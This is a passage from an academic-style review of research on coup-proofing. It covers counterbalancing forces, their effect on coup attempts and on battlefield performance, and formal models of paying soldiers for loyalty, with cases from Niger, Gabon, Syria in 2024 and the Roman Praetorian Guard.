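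Gutmann, one of the three authors, later wrote in a review of De Bruin's book that this work had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considered this consistent with her findings, and it is consistent with those on coup attempts. The three did not study whether attempts succeeded, so their results do not contradict her main finding, which concerns whether attempts succeed.

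Their test also leaves room for a real effect on attempts. In the regional comparisons, the average estimate was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points a month, so a typical regression could not rule out a change of about 0.14 points in either direction. Coups occurred in about 1 per cent of country-months, so an extra force might reduce the risk by a seventh without being detected. A test for a straight-line relationship would also miss a U-shaped one. If the yearly risk of a coup were 8 per cent with one force, 4 per cent with two and 8 per cent with three, the best straight line through those points would be flat. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor that fails such a strict test may still matter.

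The security of property rights was one of the robust factors. Countries with more secure property had fewer coup attempts, and the link was significant in 68 per cent of the regional comparisons and 83 per cent of the within-country ones. Gassebner and his co-authors suggest that control of the state is more valuable where rulers can take what they like, and that owners may support removing a ruler who takes from them. They note that protecting property is the only robust factor on their list that is largely under a government's control. But they claim only a correlation, and the causation may also run the other way, since a ruler who expects to fall soon has less reason not to seize property.

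Albrecht's study of the Middle East and North Africa, *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, suggests a different way to reconcile the findings. He argues that sophisticated coup-proofing stops one coup from leading to another and keeps a ruler in office longer, but he remains at risk, and that risk depends more on timing. Plotters act either just after power has changed hands or when a ruler has been in office so long that he has become a lame duck, and they succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them. The early danger is hard to square with Sudduth's argument that officers are weak just after a successful coup, though a new ruler may be hard to overthrow and still have many enemies who think this is their only chance.

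The main results are as follows:

| Study | Coverage | Measure | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Global, 1961–2000 | Effective number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Powell | Global, 1961–2000 | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Degree of division into rival forces | Fewest near two equal forces | No robust effect |
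| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries, 1952–2011 | Effective number of military organisations | No robust effect | Not studied |
| De Bruin | 110 countries, 1960–2010 | Forces outside army command | No fewer; more in the year after a new force | Lower |

Jin's answer to the problem of measurement is to combine sixteen indicators into one score. Eight record security forces such as presidential guards, secret police and militias. Six record whether civilians hold particular cabinet posts, and the other two record purges of officers and cuts in military spending. Jin treats coup-proofing as a hidden quantity, Θ, that makes each indicator more likely to appear:

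Pr(indicator present) = exp[α(Θ + β)] / (1 + exp[α(Θ + β)]).

Here β is how common the indicator is in general, and α is how sharply it separates heavily coup-proofed regimes from the rest. If β is 0, a regime with Θ = 0 has a 50 per cent chance of showing the indicator. If α is 1, a regime with Θ = 1 has a 73 per cent chance, so the indicator does little to distinguish the two. If α is 3, the chance is 95 per cent. The model estimates α and β from the data, so Jin does not have to decide in advance how much a militia should count compared with a civilian defence minister.

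Jin applied the model to 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The model avoids arbitrary weights, but researchers still have to choose the indicators, and they disagree about those too. Jin counts a cut in military spending as coup-proofing because it weakens the army, while Powell counts generous spending because it keeps officers content. Doubling officers' pay would therefore count as more coup-proofing on Powell's measure and less on Jin's.

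### Threatened rulers build more guards

A ruler who fears a coup has more reason to build a guard, and he is also more likely to face a coup. This makes it hard to tell what the guard did. Suppose 50 rulers are in danger, with a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and 50 are fairly safe, with a 2 per cent chance. Forty of the endangered rulers and ten of the safe ones build guards, and every guard halves the risk. The 50 rulers with guards can then expect

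40 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 2.1 attempts a year,

while the 50 without guards can expect

10 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.8.

Guards work very well in this example, yet the rulers who have them face more coups than those who don't. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that guards are useless or harmful.

None of the statistical studies fully solves this problem. Powell used a selection model, which estimates whether a coup attempt occurs and whether it succeeds as two linked steps. This accounts for the non-random sample of attempts that results from plotters choosing when to act, but does not by itself account for why some rulers built counterweights and others did not. Böhmelt and Pilster controlled for political instability, income and military rule, which helps only to the extent that these measures capture what the ruler feared. Gassebner and his co-authors compared each country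 with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries. But a ruler who recruits guards after hearing of a plot would still distort the result.

De Bruin argues that new counterweights provoke coup attempts, but acknowledges that she cannot empirically rule out the alternative, that rulers in growing danger both build counterweights and face coup attempts. Ghana supports her interpretation because the plotters named the guard and the militia among their grievances. Their testimony is useful but not conclusive, because people who have just overthrown a president will list everything they disliked about him.

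The bias could also run in the opposite direction. If rulers do more coup-proofing when the risk of a coup is low, as Sudduth found, they would tend to create new forces in safe years, which would make those forces look better at deterring coups than they are. That would strengthen the evidence for De Bruin's finding that coup attempts rise after a new force appears.

De Bruin's result on coup success is probably less vulnerable. If counterweights scared off only the weakest plots, the remaining attempts would be better planned and should succeed more often, but she finds that they succeed less often. The case studies also describe soldiers resisting, which is how one would expect a counterweight to defeat a coup. Rulers who build counterweights may still be unusually good at surviving for other reasons, such as better intelligence or more loyal generals.

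### When the guard stages the coup

Even in a small presidential guard, officers have everything that gives a plotter weight in Capozza's model: arms, command and proximity. The clearest recent example is General Tchiani's removal of President Bazoum in Niger in July 2023. A month later General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo. Gendarmes had helped Bongo survive the coup attempt of 2019, but they did not protect him from Oligui Nguema.

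*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes 2026) places Niger in a wider pattern. In Guinea, the government quickly promoted and publicly celebrated special-forces officers, who then seized power in 2021. Officers from combat-hardened units led the coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021, and junior officers from counterterrorism formations overthrew two governments in Burkina Faso in 2022. On 7 December 2025, members of Benin's Special Forces Group took over the national television station and tried to detain President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops defeated them within hours, with help from Nigerian air strikes and a rapid intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc.

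Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes argue that elite units receive money and prestige, suffer the heaviest casualties and come to see themselves as the state's main protectors. When officers in these units lose faith in the politicians, they have the means and the confidence to stage a coup. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes blame foreign partners, including the United States, for training and equipping such units while neglecting the institutions meant to control them.

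Most of these units were not counterweights, however. Benin created its special forces to fight jihadists in the north, not to protect the president from the army. Their coup attempt is better evidence about the effects of concentrating a country's best soldiers in one unit than about the effects of dividing its forces into rivals. Niger and Gabon are better evidence against counterbalancing, because in both countries the commander of the force closest to the president led the coup. Even so, showing that guards do more harm than good would require comparing the coups they staged with the coups they stopped or deterred, and nobody can observe the ones they deterred.

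### When neither side gives way

A counterweight defeats a coup by making it slower and bloodier, which can lead to war. De Bruin found that coup attempts are not especially likely to lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight raises the risk. Her book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

In September 1963 officers overthrew Juan Bosch, the elected president of the Dominican Republic. In April 1965 about 1,000 army plotters, many of whom wanted Bosch back, arrested Donald Reid Cabral, who then headed the government. Most of the armed forces waited. The National Police, which was supposed to be a counterweight to the army, largely joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds. But General Elías Wessin y Wessin, who commanded a separate armoured force outside the capital, fought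 the rebels. He had helped to overthrow Bosch and could expect little mercy if Bosch returned. The United States sent in troops within days.

The comparison supports De Bruin's argument about resistance, but Wessin y Wessin's force already existed in 1963. He sided with the plotters then, so they had little to fight. His separate force made war possible in 1965, but his interests determined whether he used it. In Sudan, the army and its most powerful counterweight seized power together in 2021 and went to war with each other in 2023.

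## What divided forces cost in war

Rival forces seldom go to war with each other, though Sudan's did. Rulers far more often need them to fight someone else, and whatever keeps their officers from plotting together also prevents them from fighting well together.

### How the loss builds up

Coup-proofing first weakens an army through promotions, because a ruler who promotes only officers he trusts has fewer able candidates. Suppose he needs ten division commanders and has 1,000 officers. If he chooses by ability alone, he can take the best 1 per cent. If he trusts only 100 of the officers, and they are no abler than the rest, he has to take the best 10 per cent of that group. The other 900 learn that skill will not get them promoted, so they have less reason to acquire it.

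The officers a ruler promotes then get little practice. A modern attack combines infantry, tanks, artillery and often aircraft, and the units have to rehearse together. But a joint exercise puts armed men on the roads and gives their commanders a reason to meet, so a ruler who fears a coup allows few exercises.

A ruler who fears a coup also has reason to limit what commanders may tell one another and decide for themselves. Suppose a battalion commander finds an undefended bridge but needs permission from the capital to cross it. His request goes up through brigade, division and corps, and the answer returns the same way. If each of the four links takes half an hour in each direction, he waits four hours. An enemy whose battalion commanders make their own decisions may have blown up the bridge by then.

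Finally, dividing the forces leaves less equipment for the front. A ruler who keeps 200 of his 300 modern tanks around the capital has 100 for the front. Powell adds that building up counterweights takes resources away from the regular army.

In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi promoted officers by ethnic and religious affiliation, moved them often, restricted joint training and built a large parallel security apparatus. Sudduth's (2016) review of earlier research, *Coup-proofing and civil war*, links these measures to Libya's poor performance in its war with Chad.

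In *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge sorts the coup-proofing practices that affect combat into four areas: promotions, training, command and the handling of information. She argues that how closely a ruler controls his army matters much less than whether he uses that control to demand hard training and reward success in battle, or to prevent both. Hitler and David Ben-Gurion both kept their officers under close personal control, and both had effective armies.

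### Evidence from wars between states

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested whether coup-proofing makes armies fight worse by comparing each country's coup-proofing with its opponent's. They expected the more heavily coup-proofed side to have weaker leadership, less initiative and poorer coordination. As Sudduth describes it, they measured performance by the number of attackers killed for every defender killed. That number rose as the attacker's coup-proofing increased relative to the defender's.

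Casualties are an imperfect measure of an army's skill. Talmadge points out that American losses in the 1991 Gulf War were low because the troops were good, but an army that runs away can also have low losses, as South Korea's did in 1950. The ratio of enemy deaths to an army's own deaths partly solves this problem, since soldiers who run away also kill few of the enemy. But it still leaves out prisoners, who may account for most of an army's losses when it collapses.

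Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that states that engaged in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win interstate wars, as were states whose armies had a significant role inside the country. Both results held after they accounted for regime type and material capabilities. They built a new dataset on wartime civil-military relations because many earlier researchers had only checked whether a country had recently had a coup. By that measure, the United States and Iraq were alike in 1991, even though American officers had a strong norm against seizing power and Saddam Hussein had purged anyone who might have been able to.

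Victory is also an imperfect measure of how well an army fights. Germany fought well and lost two world wars, and the Soviet Union fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. Rulers also choose many of their wars. Powell argues that a coup-proofed autocrat has less reason to use foreign conflict to strengthen his position, because he is already safer at home and his army is weaker. The record of wins and losses would understate the harm of coup-proofing if he avoids wars he would lose, and overstate it if enemies attack him because he looks weak. Still, the two studies use different outcomes and point in the same direction, so the result is less likely to come from a flaw in either measure.

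A national average also doesn't show where in a country the loss falls. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes the relationship between distance from the capital and the performance of government troops. Troops are usually expected to fight worse further from the capital, where supplies and reinforcements take longer to arrive. Counterbalancing could strengthen this effect, because the ruler keeps his best units at home. It could also weaken it, because he watches and obstructs the units near the palace most. A brigade 800 kilometres away is little use in a coup, so he could loosen his control over distant units at little risk.

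### The same Iraqi army, before and after

Any comparison between countries may reflect some other difference between them. Iraq offers a better test because the same ruler changed his methods during a war.

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, many of Saddam's loyal officers proved incompetent. Their slow advance gave Iran's army time to recover from the disarray that followed the 1979 revolution. Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons, while Iran had three times the population and a larger economy. Neither side could make much use of its advantages, and most of the next six years were a bloody stalemate. Iran's army was also divided, as its leaders never properly integrated the old regular units, many of which the Americans had trained, with the new revolutionary forces.

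In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses declassified documents and new histories to trace how Saddam changed his policies on promotions, training, command and information as he came to see the foreign enemy as the greater danger. Iraqi troops fought much better in the later years of the war. After the war ended, he went back to fearing his own officers, and the army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003.

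Iraqi culture, Saddam's dictatorship and the country's level of development could hardly have changed much in a few years, so they cannot explain the army's improvement against Iran. But Saddam also enlarged the Republican Guard, Iran grew tired, and Iraq made heavy use of chemical weapons, all of which may have contributed. The defeats of 1991 and 2003 are weaker evidence, because the United States led the other side and would probably have beaten a well-run Iraqi army too, though more slowly and with heavier losses.

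South Vietnam's leaders generally handled promotions and command badly, but they treated the army's 1st Division better than the rest. Talmadge finds that this division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. The South Vietnamese divisions that fought poorly had the same government and the same enemy. However, the leaders may have trusted the 1st Division because it was already good, in which case their trust explains less of its performance.

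### Forces with different jobs

Some countries have several armed forces for different kinds of work. India needs large mechanised forces to deter Pakistan and lighter, more mobile ones to fight insurgents. Its security apparatus is highly fragmented, though it faces little danger of a coup. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this "differentiation" and argues that it should make forces more effective, because each trains and equips for a particular task.

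His other example is Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba. The interior ministry had its own forces to deal with unrest, and the army had three well-trained brigades that were allowed to exercise together. The government called on the army only when the police could not cope. Soldiers resented having to help suppress uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there were no reports of insubordination.

Dworschak tested the argument on defections, in which soldiers leave the state's forces to join an uprising. Earlier researchers had found that counterbalancing makes defections more likely, at least when a ruler takes it far enough. Using a Bayesian multilevel model, which accounts for similarities among observations from the same country, Dworschak found that specialised forces were less likely to defect. He explains this partly by soldiers' reluctance to be on the losing side, which gives them less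 reason to defect if their force can handle the uprising.

This result concerns loyalty during uprisings, so it does not directly show that specialised forces win more battles. The two kinds of division are also hard to tell apart. Dworschak defines differentiation as division without the other coup-proofing measures, such as bans on joint training. On that definition, much of the harm that researchers attribute to counterbalancing may come from the measures that accompany it. This fits Talmadge's findings, since she also blames particular practices. If those measures are the cause, a ruler could keep a separate guard and lose little in war by letting it train with the army, but the two could then plot together more easily.

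### Why a ruler may accept a weaker army

A coup can remove a ruler in a night, while rebels in a distant province may take years to reach him. Suppose that with a strong, unified army he has a 6 per cent chance each year of losing power to a coup and a 1 per cent chance of losing it to rebels. With a divided army the figures are 2 and 3 per cent. Dividing the army lowers his total risk from 7 to 5 per cent a year, even though it triples the risk from rebels. People in the rebel province suffer most of the harm from dividing the army.

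Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, calls this exchange "risk substitution". Using data on African states, he found that having more counterweights significantly raised a country's risk of civil conflict. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, connects it to the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst's earlier observation that African regimes often reach an equilibrium in which the capital is stable while the countryside is in chaos.

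A ruler may also keep power after losing a foreign war. Sudduth's review cites research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes face few consequences at home after a defeat, because the officers who might punish them cannot organise a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, ruled for another twelve years after losing Kuwait in 1991.

Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have coup-proofed their armies and face external threats make up for their military weakness by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Their tests on global data from 1970 to 2001 support this. These substitutes are attractive because an ally's air force or a few chemical shells can stop an enemy without the ruler having to trust his own generals with more tanks. For alliances, the causation may partly run the other way, since a ruler with a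 powerful patron can divide his army at less risk.

### When a strong enemy makes an army loyal

McMahon and Slantchev work out when a dangerous enemy makes a ruler's army more loyal, even though the ruler has to strengthen the army to face that enemy. Strengthening it should otherwise worsen the guardianship dilemma.

In their model a ruler chooses a general and decides how much to give him. The strength of the general's army, *s*, is his competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the enemy a strength of *T*. An army of strength *s* beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *s*/(*s* + *x*). If the general is loyal and defeats the enemy, he enjoys a benefit *b*. If he stages a coup, he pays a cost *c* whatever happens and must defeat both the guards and the enemy to enjoy the full prize of 1. Losing to either leaves him with nothing. He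 stays loyal if

*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ [*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*.

If an army has a strength of 4, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.30, then against an enemy of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal. The stronger enemy lowers the value of both options, but it lowers the coup's value more, because the general might seize the palace and then lose everything to the invader. This result depends on the coup's cost, *c*. If *c* were zero, the chance of beating the enemy would cancel out of the comparison, and the enemy's strength would not affect the general's choice.

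When the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, he can always keep the general loyal by limiting his resources. No coups occur in this version of the model, although the army is sometimes too weak for its task. Coups can occur when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. In the example, a ruler who expects the strong enemy gives the army a strength of 4, and the general overthrows him if the enemy turns out to be weak. To prevent this, the ruler must limit the army to a strength of about 2.2. If the strong enemy then appears, the army's chance of winning is about 35 per cent instead of 50.

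The model also gives a reason to doubt that rulers want incompetent generals. A ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence, so he does better to hire the most able man he can find in a privileged group and limit the resources he gives him. McMahon and Slantchev checked this against Iraq's high command. Of the 27 men besides Saddam who held senior posts in 1987 or 1988, 11 kept the same position after the war, 8 received promotions, 2 retired, 1 died in combat and 1 died in an accident. McMahon and Slantchev could not trace the other four. Excluding the two deaths, Saddam kept 76 per cent of the men even if he purged all four.

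They present this as evidence against Talmadge's view that Saddam stopped valuing competence once the danger had passed. The count of generals is evidence against a wholesale purge of able commanders, but it doesn't measure the changes in training, command and information that she also describes. If many of the same men were in charge when the army fought badly in 1991, the restrictions on them may have mattered more than which generals held command.

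Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of coups declines during prolonged wars between states. McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts the same decline, but Talmadge and Piplani explain it differently, arguing that a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

Mali is harder to reconcile with the model. In March 2012 soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré during a Tuareg rebellion. Soldiers had already questioned his government's commitment to the fight, and the coup grew out of his attempt to calm a mutiny at an army base. In the model, a general has the same army after a coup as before it. But if he believes that the ruler is denying the army resources, and that he could equip it properly once in power, a strong enemy gives him another reason to stage a coup.

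### When the army steps aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model a general has to fight the enemy, but in Paine's he can stand aside. Paine's ruler chooses between a competent army and a personalist one, whose officers depend on him so heavily that they expect to lose everything if he falls. The competent army is better at defeating rebels or a popular uprising, and its advantage grows with the size of the threat. But its officers have skills that a new government could use.

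Suppose the present regime is worth 100 to the officers of a competent army. If it falls, they keep something worth 70 if they stood aside, or 35 if they fought for the ruler and lost. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 35 = 87,

and they defend him. If the uprising grows until their chance is 40 per cent, fighting is worth 61, and they step aside. A personalist army might have only a 25 per cent chance against the same uprising, but its officers get nothing if they let the ruler fall, so they fight. The ruler therefore survives a quarter of the time with the worse army and never with the better one.

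This result depends on what happens to the officers after a transition. Paine proves in *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* that if their prospects are good enough, the ruler prefers a personalist army however large the threat becomes. If the rebels are radicals who would destroy the officers along with the ruler, a competent army has strong reason to fight, so he can safely choose one. McMahon and Slantchev in effect assume this kind of enemy, because in their model a general who loses is left with nothing. A capable officer corps is more dangerous to a ruler whose opponents are moderates who would replace him but keep the army.

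### Syria in 2024

On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, Syria's main armed opposition group, began an offensive near Aleppo. By 8 December it had taken Damascus, and President Bashar al-Asad, Hafez's son, had fled. His army, which had survived 13 years of civil war, collapsed in those 11 days.

Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the collapse on coup-proofing. He argues that rival intelligence services had dominated and weakened the army for decades, and that this caused the corruption and desertion which other analysts cite. He notes that between 2014 and 2017 Hezbollah and Iranian officers coordinated the operations of Syrian units, a job the army's own commanders could not do.

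A senior Syrian officer who served in the Aleppo command describes similar problems in New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*. Before the attack, each security agency predicted a different direction, and only Military Intelligence was right. Two generals competed for control of the front, and the leadership sidelined the one with more experience there. The officer has an interest in blaming spies and rivals, but these are the failures one would expect from agencies designed to compete.

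Many of the other causes of the collapse of Assad's army had little to do with divided forces. The soldiers' last monthly pay was worth barely more than $20. One conscript told Reuters that his outpost had three men instead of nine because some had bribed the commander to let them leave (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, Citizen Digital). Russia was fighting in Ukraine, Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, and the Russian and Iranian advisers pulled out of Aleppo. Russia's air force took no part in the counteroffensive.

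The timing suggests these other causes were decisive. Syria's forces had been divided since the 1970s, and the regime had survived worse offensives while it had allies. Coup-proofing probably made the army dependent on foreign help, and poverty and corruption left it with few men willing to fight when that help stopped. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, also warns against treating Asad's personal control as purely destructive. His informal networks in the army helped hold it together during the civil war, and the army weakened further when he neglected them.

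None of this fully explains why loyal, well-trained units did not defend Damascus. Sayigh suggests that senior commanders gave up when they saw that Asad could no longer get foreign support. Asad had also let living standards collapse among the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men defending him. Egypt's commanders had eased Hosni Mubarak out of office in 2011 and kept their position, but Syria's lacked the political independence to take over.

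Many of these officers looked like the personalist kind in Paine's model, with little to hope for after Asad. But the model's logic weakens when the chance of winning falls close to zero, because soldiers who fight then risk their lives for almost nothing. The soldiers could also go home, an option that is not in the model. Thousands did so on foot, and former soldiers were soon queuing at the new authorities' "reconciliation centres".

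## Why rival forces are paid in rents

Many of Syria's badly paid soldiers deserted in December 2024. Underpaid officers are a greater threat because they command armed men and can attempt a coup. A ruler with several armed forces has to make loyalty worth more than a coup to the leaders of each, and much of what he gives them is rents rather than salary.

### The price of loyalty

Suppose the leaders of a force are considering a coup that has a probability *p* of success. Taking power is worth *V* to them. If they fail, prison or execution costs them *F*. Let *w* be what the ruler pays them above what they could earn as civilians. They give up *w* as soon as they rebel, so they stay loyal if

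*w* ≥ *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

This is the no-coup condition. Let *V* be 100 and *F* be 20, in millions of dollars. A single army with a 60 per cent chance of success then needs

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52.

Now the ruler splits the army into two forces, and each would have to get past the other to reach the palace. If each has a 30 per cent chance, each needs

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16,

or 32 for the two together. He saves 20.

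The saving depends on the punishment, because splitting the army adds a second group of officers who stand to lose 20 if they fail. If *F* were zero, the ruler would gain nothing from the split. Halving each force's odds would halve the rent it needed from 60 to 30, but he would have two forces to pay. He can save more if the rivals would fight each other hard. If that cut each force's chance of success to 20 per cent, each would need 4, for a total of 8.

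This calculation assumes that the forces act separately. If their commanders can agree to rebel together, with a 60 per cent chance of success and a joint loss of 20 if they fail, the total payment needed to keep them loyal returns to 52. If each force were still paid 16, it could expect to gain 10 by joining the plot.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Pay per force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
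| One army | 60% | 52 | 52 |
| Two forces that act separately | 30% each | 16 | 32 |
| Two forces that can collude | 60% jointly | 26 | 52 |

The commanders may stay loyal because they fear each other. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that his partner will turn on him after the coup. A successful coup then brings him either the whole prize or a loss of 40, an average of 30, instead of half the prize. With a 0.6 chance of success and a punishment of 10 as his half of the joint penalty for failure, the plot is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 to him. He already gets 16, so he stays loyal. Counterbalancing therefore saves money only while the rivals distrust each other.

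A second force also needs its own headquarters, barracks and depots, since it could not counter the army while sharing the army's. If these cost 12, the saving falls from 20 to 8. If the commanders then become willing to plot together, as army and police officers were in Ghana, the ruler has to pay 64, more than he paid with one army.

### Promises of future pay

The condition treats *w* as already paid, but most pay lies in the future, and soldiers have to trust the ruler to deliver it. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) model this problem in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*. In their model, a rich elite governs and fears that a democracy would tax it. It can either allow democracy or recruit an army from the poorer citizens to repress the rest.

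The army can turn on the elite. A coup succeeds with probability *γ*, and the soldiers then hold power for good, tax everyone at the rate that raises the most money and share the proceeds, which gives each of them *m* a year. If the coup fails, the country becomes a democracy and the soldiers return to ordinary work, which is worth *a* a year. Failed plotters lose their army pay but suffer no other punishment. Income next year is worth only a fraction *β* of income now. To prevent a coup, the elite must pay each soldier every year at least

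*w* = *βγm* + *β*(1 − *γ*)*a*.

If *β* = 0.9, *m* = 100, *a* = 20 and the chance of success is 10 per cent, the elite must pay 9 + 16.2, or about 25, which is 5 more than the soldiers would earn in ordinary work. Economists call this an efficiency wage, meaning pay high enough that a worker does not want to risk losing it. The soldiers can count on this pay because the elite will need them next year as much as it does now.

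Suppose instead that repression fails and a democracy inherits the army. Voters have no use for soldiers whose job was to repress them, and in the model they can disband the army after one period, here a year. The soldiers know this. The new government therefore has a single year's pay with which to outbid a coup whose proceeds would last for good. It must offer

*w* = [*β*/(1 − *β*)] × *γ*(*m* − *a*) = 9 × 0.1 × 80 = 72,

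almost three times as much as the elite. It can afford this, because taxes can raise up to 100 per soldier. But if a coup has a 30 per cent chance of success, the elite needs to pay about 40 and the democracy 216. The democracy cannot raise that much, so the army rebels. Voters and soldiers would both be better off with steady pay over many years, but nobody can hold the voters to a promise of it.

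The size of the gap depends on how quickly a government can disband an army, as McMahon and Slantchev's objection implies. If reformers had only a 20 per cent chance of disbanding it each year, the same calculation would give a wage of about 35 instead of 72. Similarly, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a democracy facing a foreign enemy can more credibly promise to keep paying its army, because it needs the army for defence. Oil and other natural resources make democracies more likely to fall to coups, because soldiers who take power also gain control of the resources. The effect on a ruling elite is ambiguous, because soldiers have more to gain from a coup but the elite has more money to pay them.

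The model has one army, but its logic suggests a problem for a ruler with several. Each extra force makes the others easier to do without, so their officers have less reason to believe he will still be paying them in five years. Syria's Defence Companies lost their privileged pay in this way in 1984. Splitting the army reduces the amount a ruler must pay for loyalty, but it also makes soldiers want more of that pay in advance.

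A government can also make its promises to soldiers credible by building an army too big for anyone to cut. In *Persistence of Civil Wars*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2009) show that a government fighting rebels may choose a larger army than the war requires. Its soldiers know that no later government can disband them, so they do not need to seize power to protect their pay. Hosni Mubarak's Egypt is one of the paper's examples. A government whose income the war barely affects may instead keep a small army and let the war go on, as Mobutu Sese Seko did in Zaire.

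### Smaller and weaker armies

Besley and Robinson argue in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (2010) that a ruler who cannot credibly promise to pay his army can keep it small instead. Amegashie explains in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014) that the choice in their two-period model depends on whether the ruler can commit to an efficiency wage in the second period.

The earlier numbers show how the choice works. With *V* at 100 and *F* at 20, the no-coup condition becomes

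*w* ≥ 120*p* − 20.

If soldiers trust a ruler to pay them 16, he can let the army's chance of a successful coup rise to 30 per cent. If they do not trust him to pay anything, he must hold that chance to one in six, where fear of punishment alone deters them. An army that weak may not be much use against anyone else. Counterbalancing lets him keep more soldiers, because it lowers each force's chance of a successful coup without reducing the total number of troops.

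Amegashie doubts that weaker armies are always cheaper. He separates the pay that prevents a coup from the pay that gets soldiers to defend the ruler when citizens revolt. Fighting is dangerous, so soldiers will do it only if it sufficiently improves their chance of keeping their privileges. Suppose they need an expected gain of at least 6 to fight. If fighting cuts the revolt's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent, the ruler's survival must be worth at least 20 to them. If they are so weak that fighting cuts the chance only to 40 per cent, his survival must be worth at least 60. In one equilibrium of Amegashie's model, the ruler therefore pays a weaker army more. This result requires a population ready to rebel, so it applies better to Syria in 2024 than to a country where officers might attempt a coup but the population is quiet.

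### The sale of the Roman throne

Cash is the simplest way to pay soldiers, and the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, once auctioned the empire for it. The main accounts are by two historians of the period, Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1927 translation) and Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation). According to Johns's *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire* (2026), the Guard had grown used to high pay under the emperor Commodus, and his successor, Pertinax, threatened that pay. Soldiers of the Guard killed Pertinax in March 193.

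Two senators then competed for the throne at the Guard's camp. One was Sulpicianus, the city prefect and Pertinax's father-in-law, and the other was the wealthy Didius Julianus. Dio writes that they bid each other up to 20,000 sesterces per soldier. Julianus then offered 5,000 more and won. For a guard of, say, 8,000 men, his bid would come to 200 million sesterces.

The nineteenth-century historian Niebuhr could not believe that the two men had really bid as if at an auction. But according to a biographical entry on Perseids, a digital library of classical texts, the evidence is as good as any for the ancient world, since Dio was in Rome and attended the Senate that night. The bidding took place at the camp, however, so Dio probably heard about it from others.

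The Guard could profit from a coup without a general who wanted to rule, because it could sell the throne to a civilian, and a second bidder could raise the price. The soldiers also wanted a buyer they could trust. Herodian reports that they kept Sulpicianus out because they feared he would avenge his son-in-law. They let Julianus in by ladder and would not open the gates until they were sure of their bounty.

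Julianus lasted about nine weeks. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus died "deserted by all", in Herodian's words. Severus then captured the Guard by a trick, and Dio records that he executed the men who had taken part in killing Pertinax. The Praetorians could take the palace but could not hold it against a frontier army. A lump sum like their bounty also gives soldiers little reason to fight for the man who paid it, because once they have received it they can keep it even if he falls.

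### Monopolies, land and smuggling routes

A salary gives the guard a regular income, but the ruler must first collect taxes to pay it, which may be difficult where few people file accounts and many tax officials take bribes. The ruler can instead give the guard a monopoly, which needs no tax officials. Suppose a country imports 5 million tonnes of cement a year at $60 a tonne. The ruler gives the guard the sole right to import it, and the guard raises the price to $80. Sales fall to 4 million tonnes, and the guard makes $20 a tonne, or $80 million a year, without the treasury handling any of it. The buyers pay the $80 million, and some people give up building altogether. Unused state land, road contracts and the right to wave lorries through a border post also cost the treasury nothing up front.

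The ruler can also keep such payments secret. Nkrumah's opponents could quote the yearly cost of his guard, but an import licence does not appear in the budget. The regular army has less to resent if it cannot see how much better off the guard is. Foreign lenders who would object to a doubled military budget may not notice a customs exemption.

Rents also give officers a reason to defend the ruler who grants them. Suppose a guard captain receives a salary of 50, and any new government would pay him 45 for the same work. He loses 5 if the ruler falls, and may decide that this is not worth dying for. If he instead receives a salary of 30 and a share of a smuggling route worth 20, his total income is the same, but he loses at least 20 if the ruler falls, because a new government would close the route or give it to its own men. This matters most for a counterweight, which is useful only if its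 officers resist when the army attempts a coup.

But the captain must also trust the ruler not to take the route away. That trust is easier if the captain's men hold the border post, because the ruler would have to fight for it. However, the more firmly a force controls its own income, the less that income depends on the ruler, so solving the soldiers' commitment problem this way can create a new one for the ruler.

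### Privileges that keep the peace

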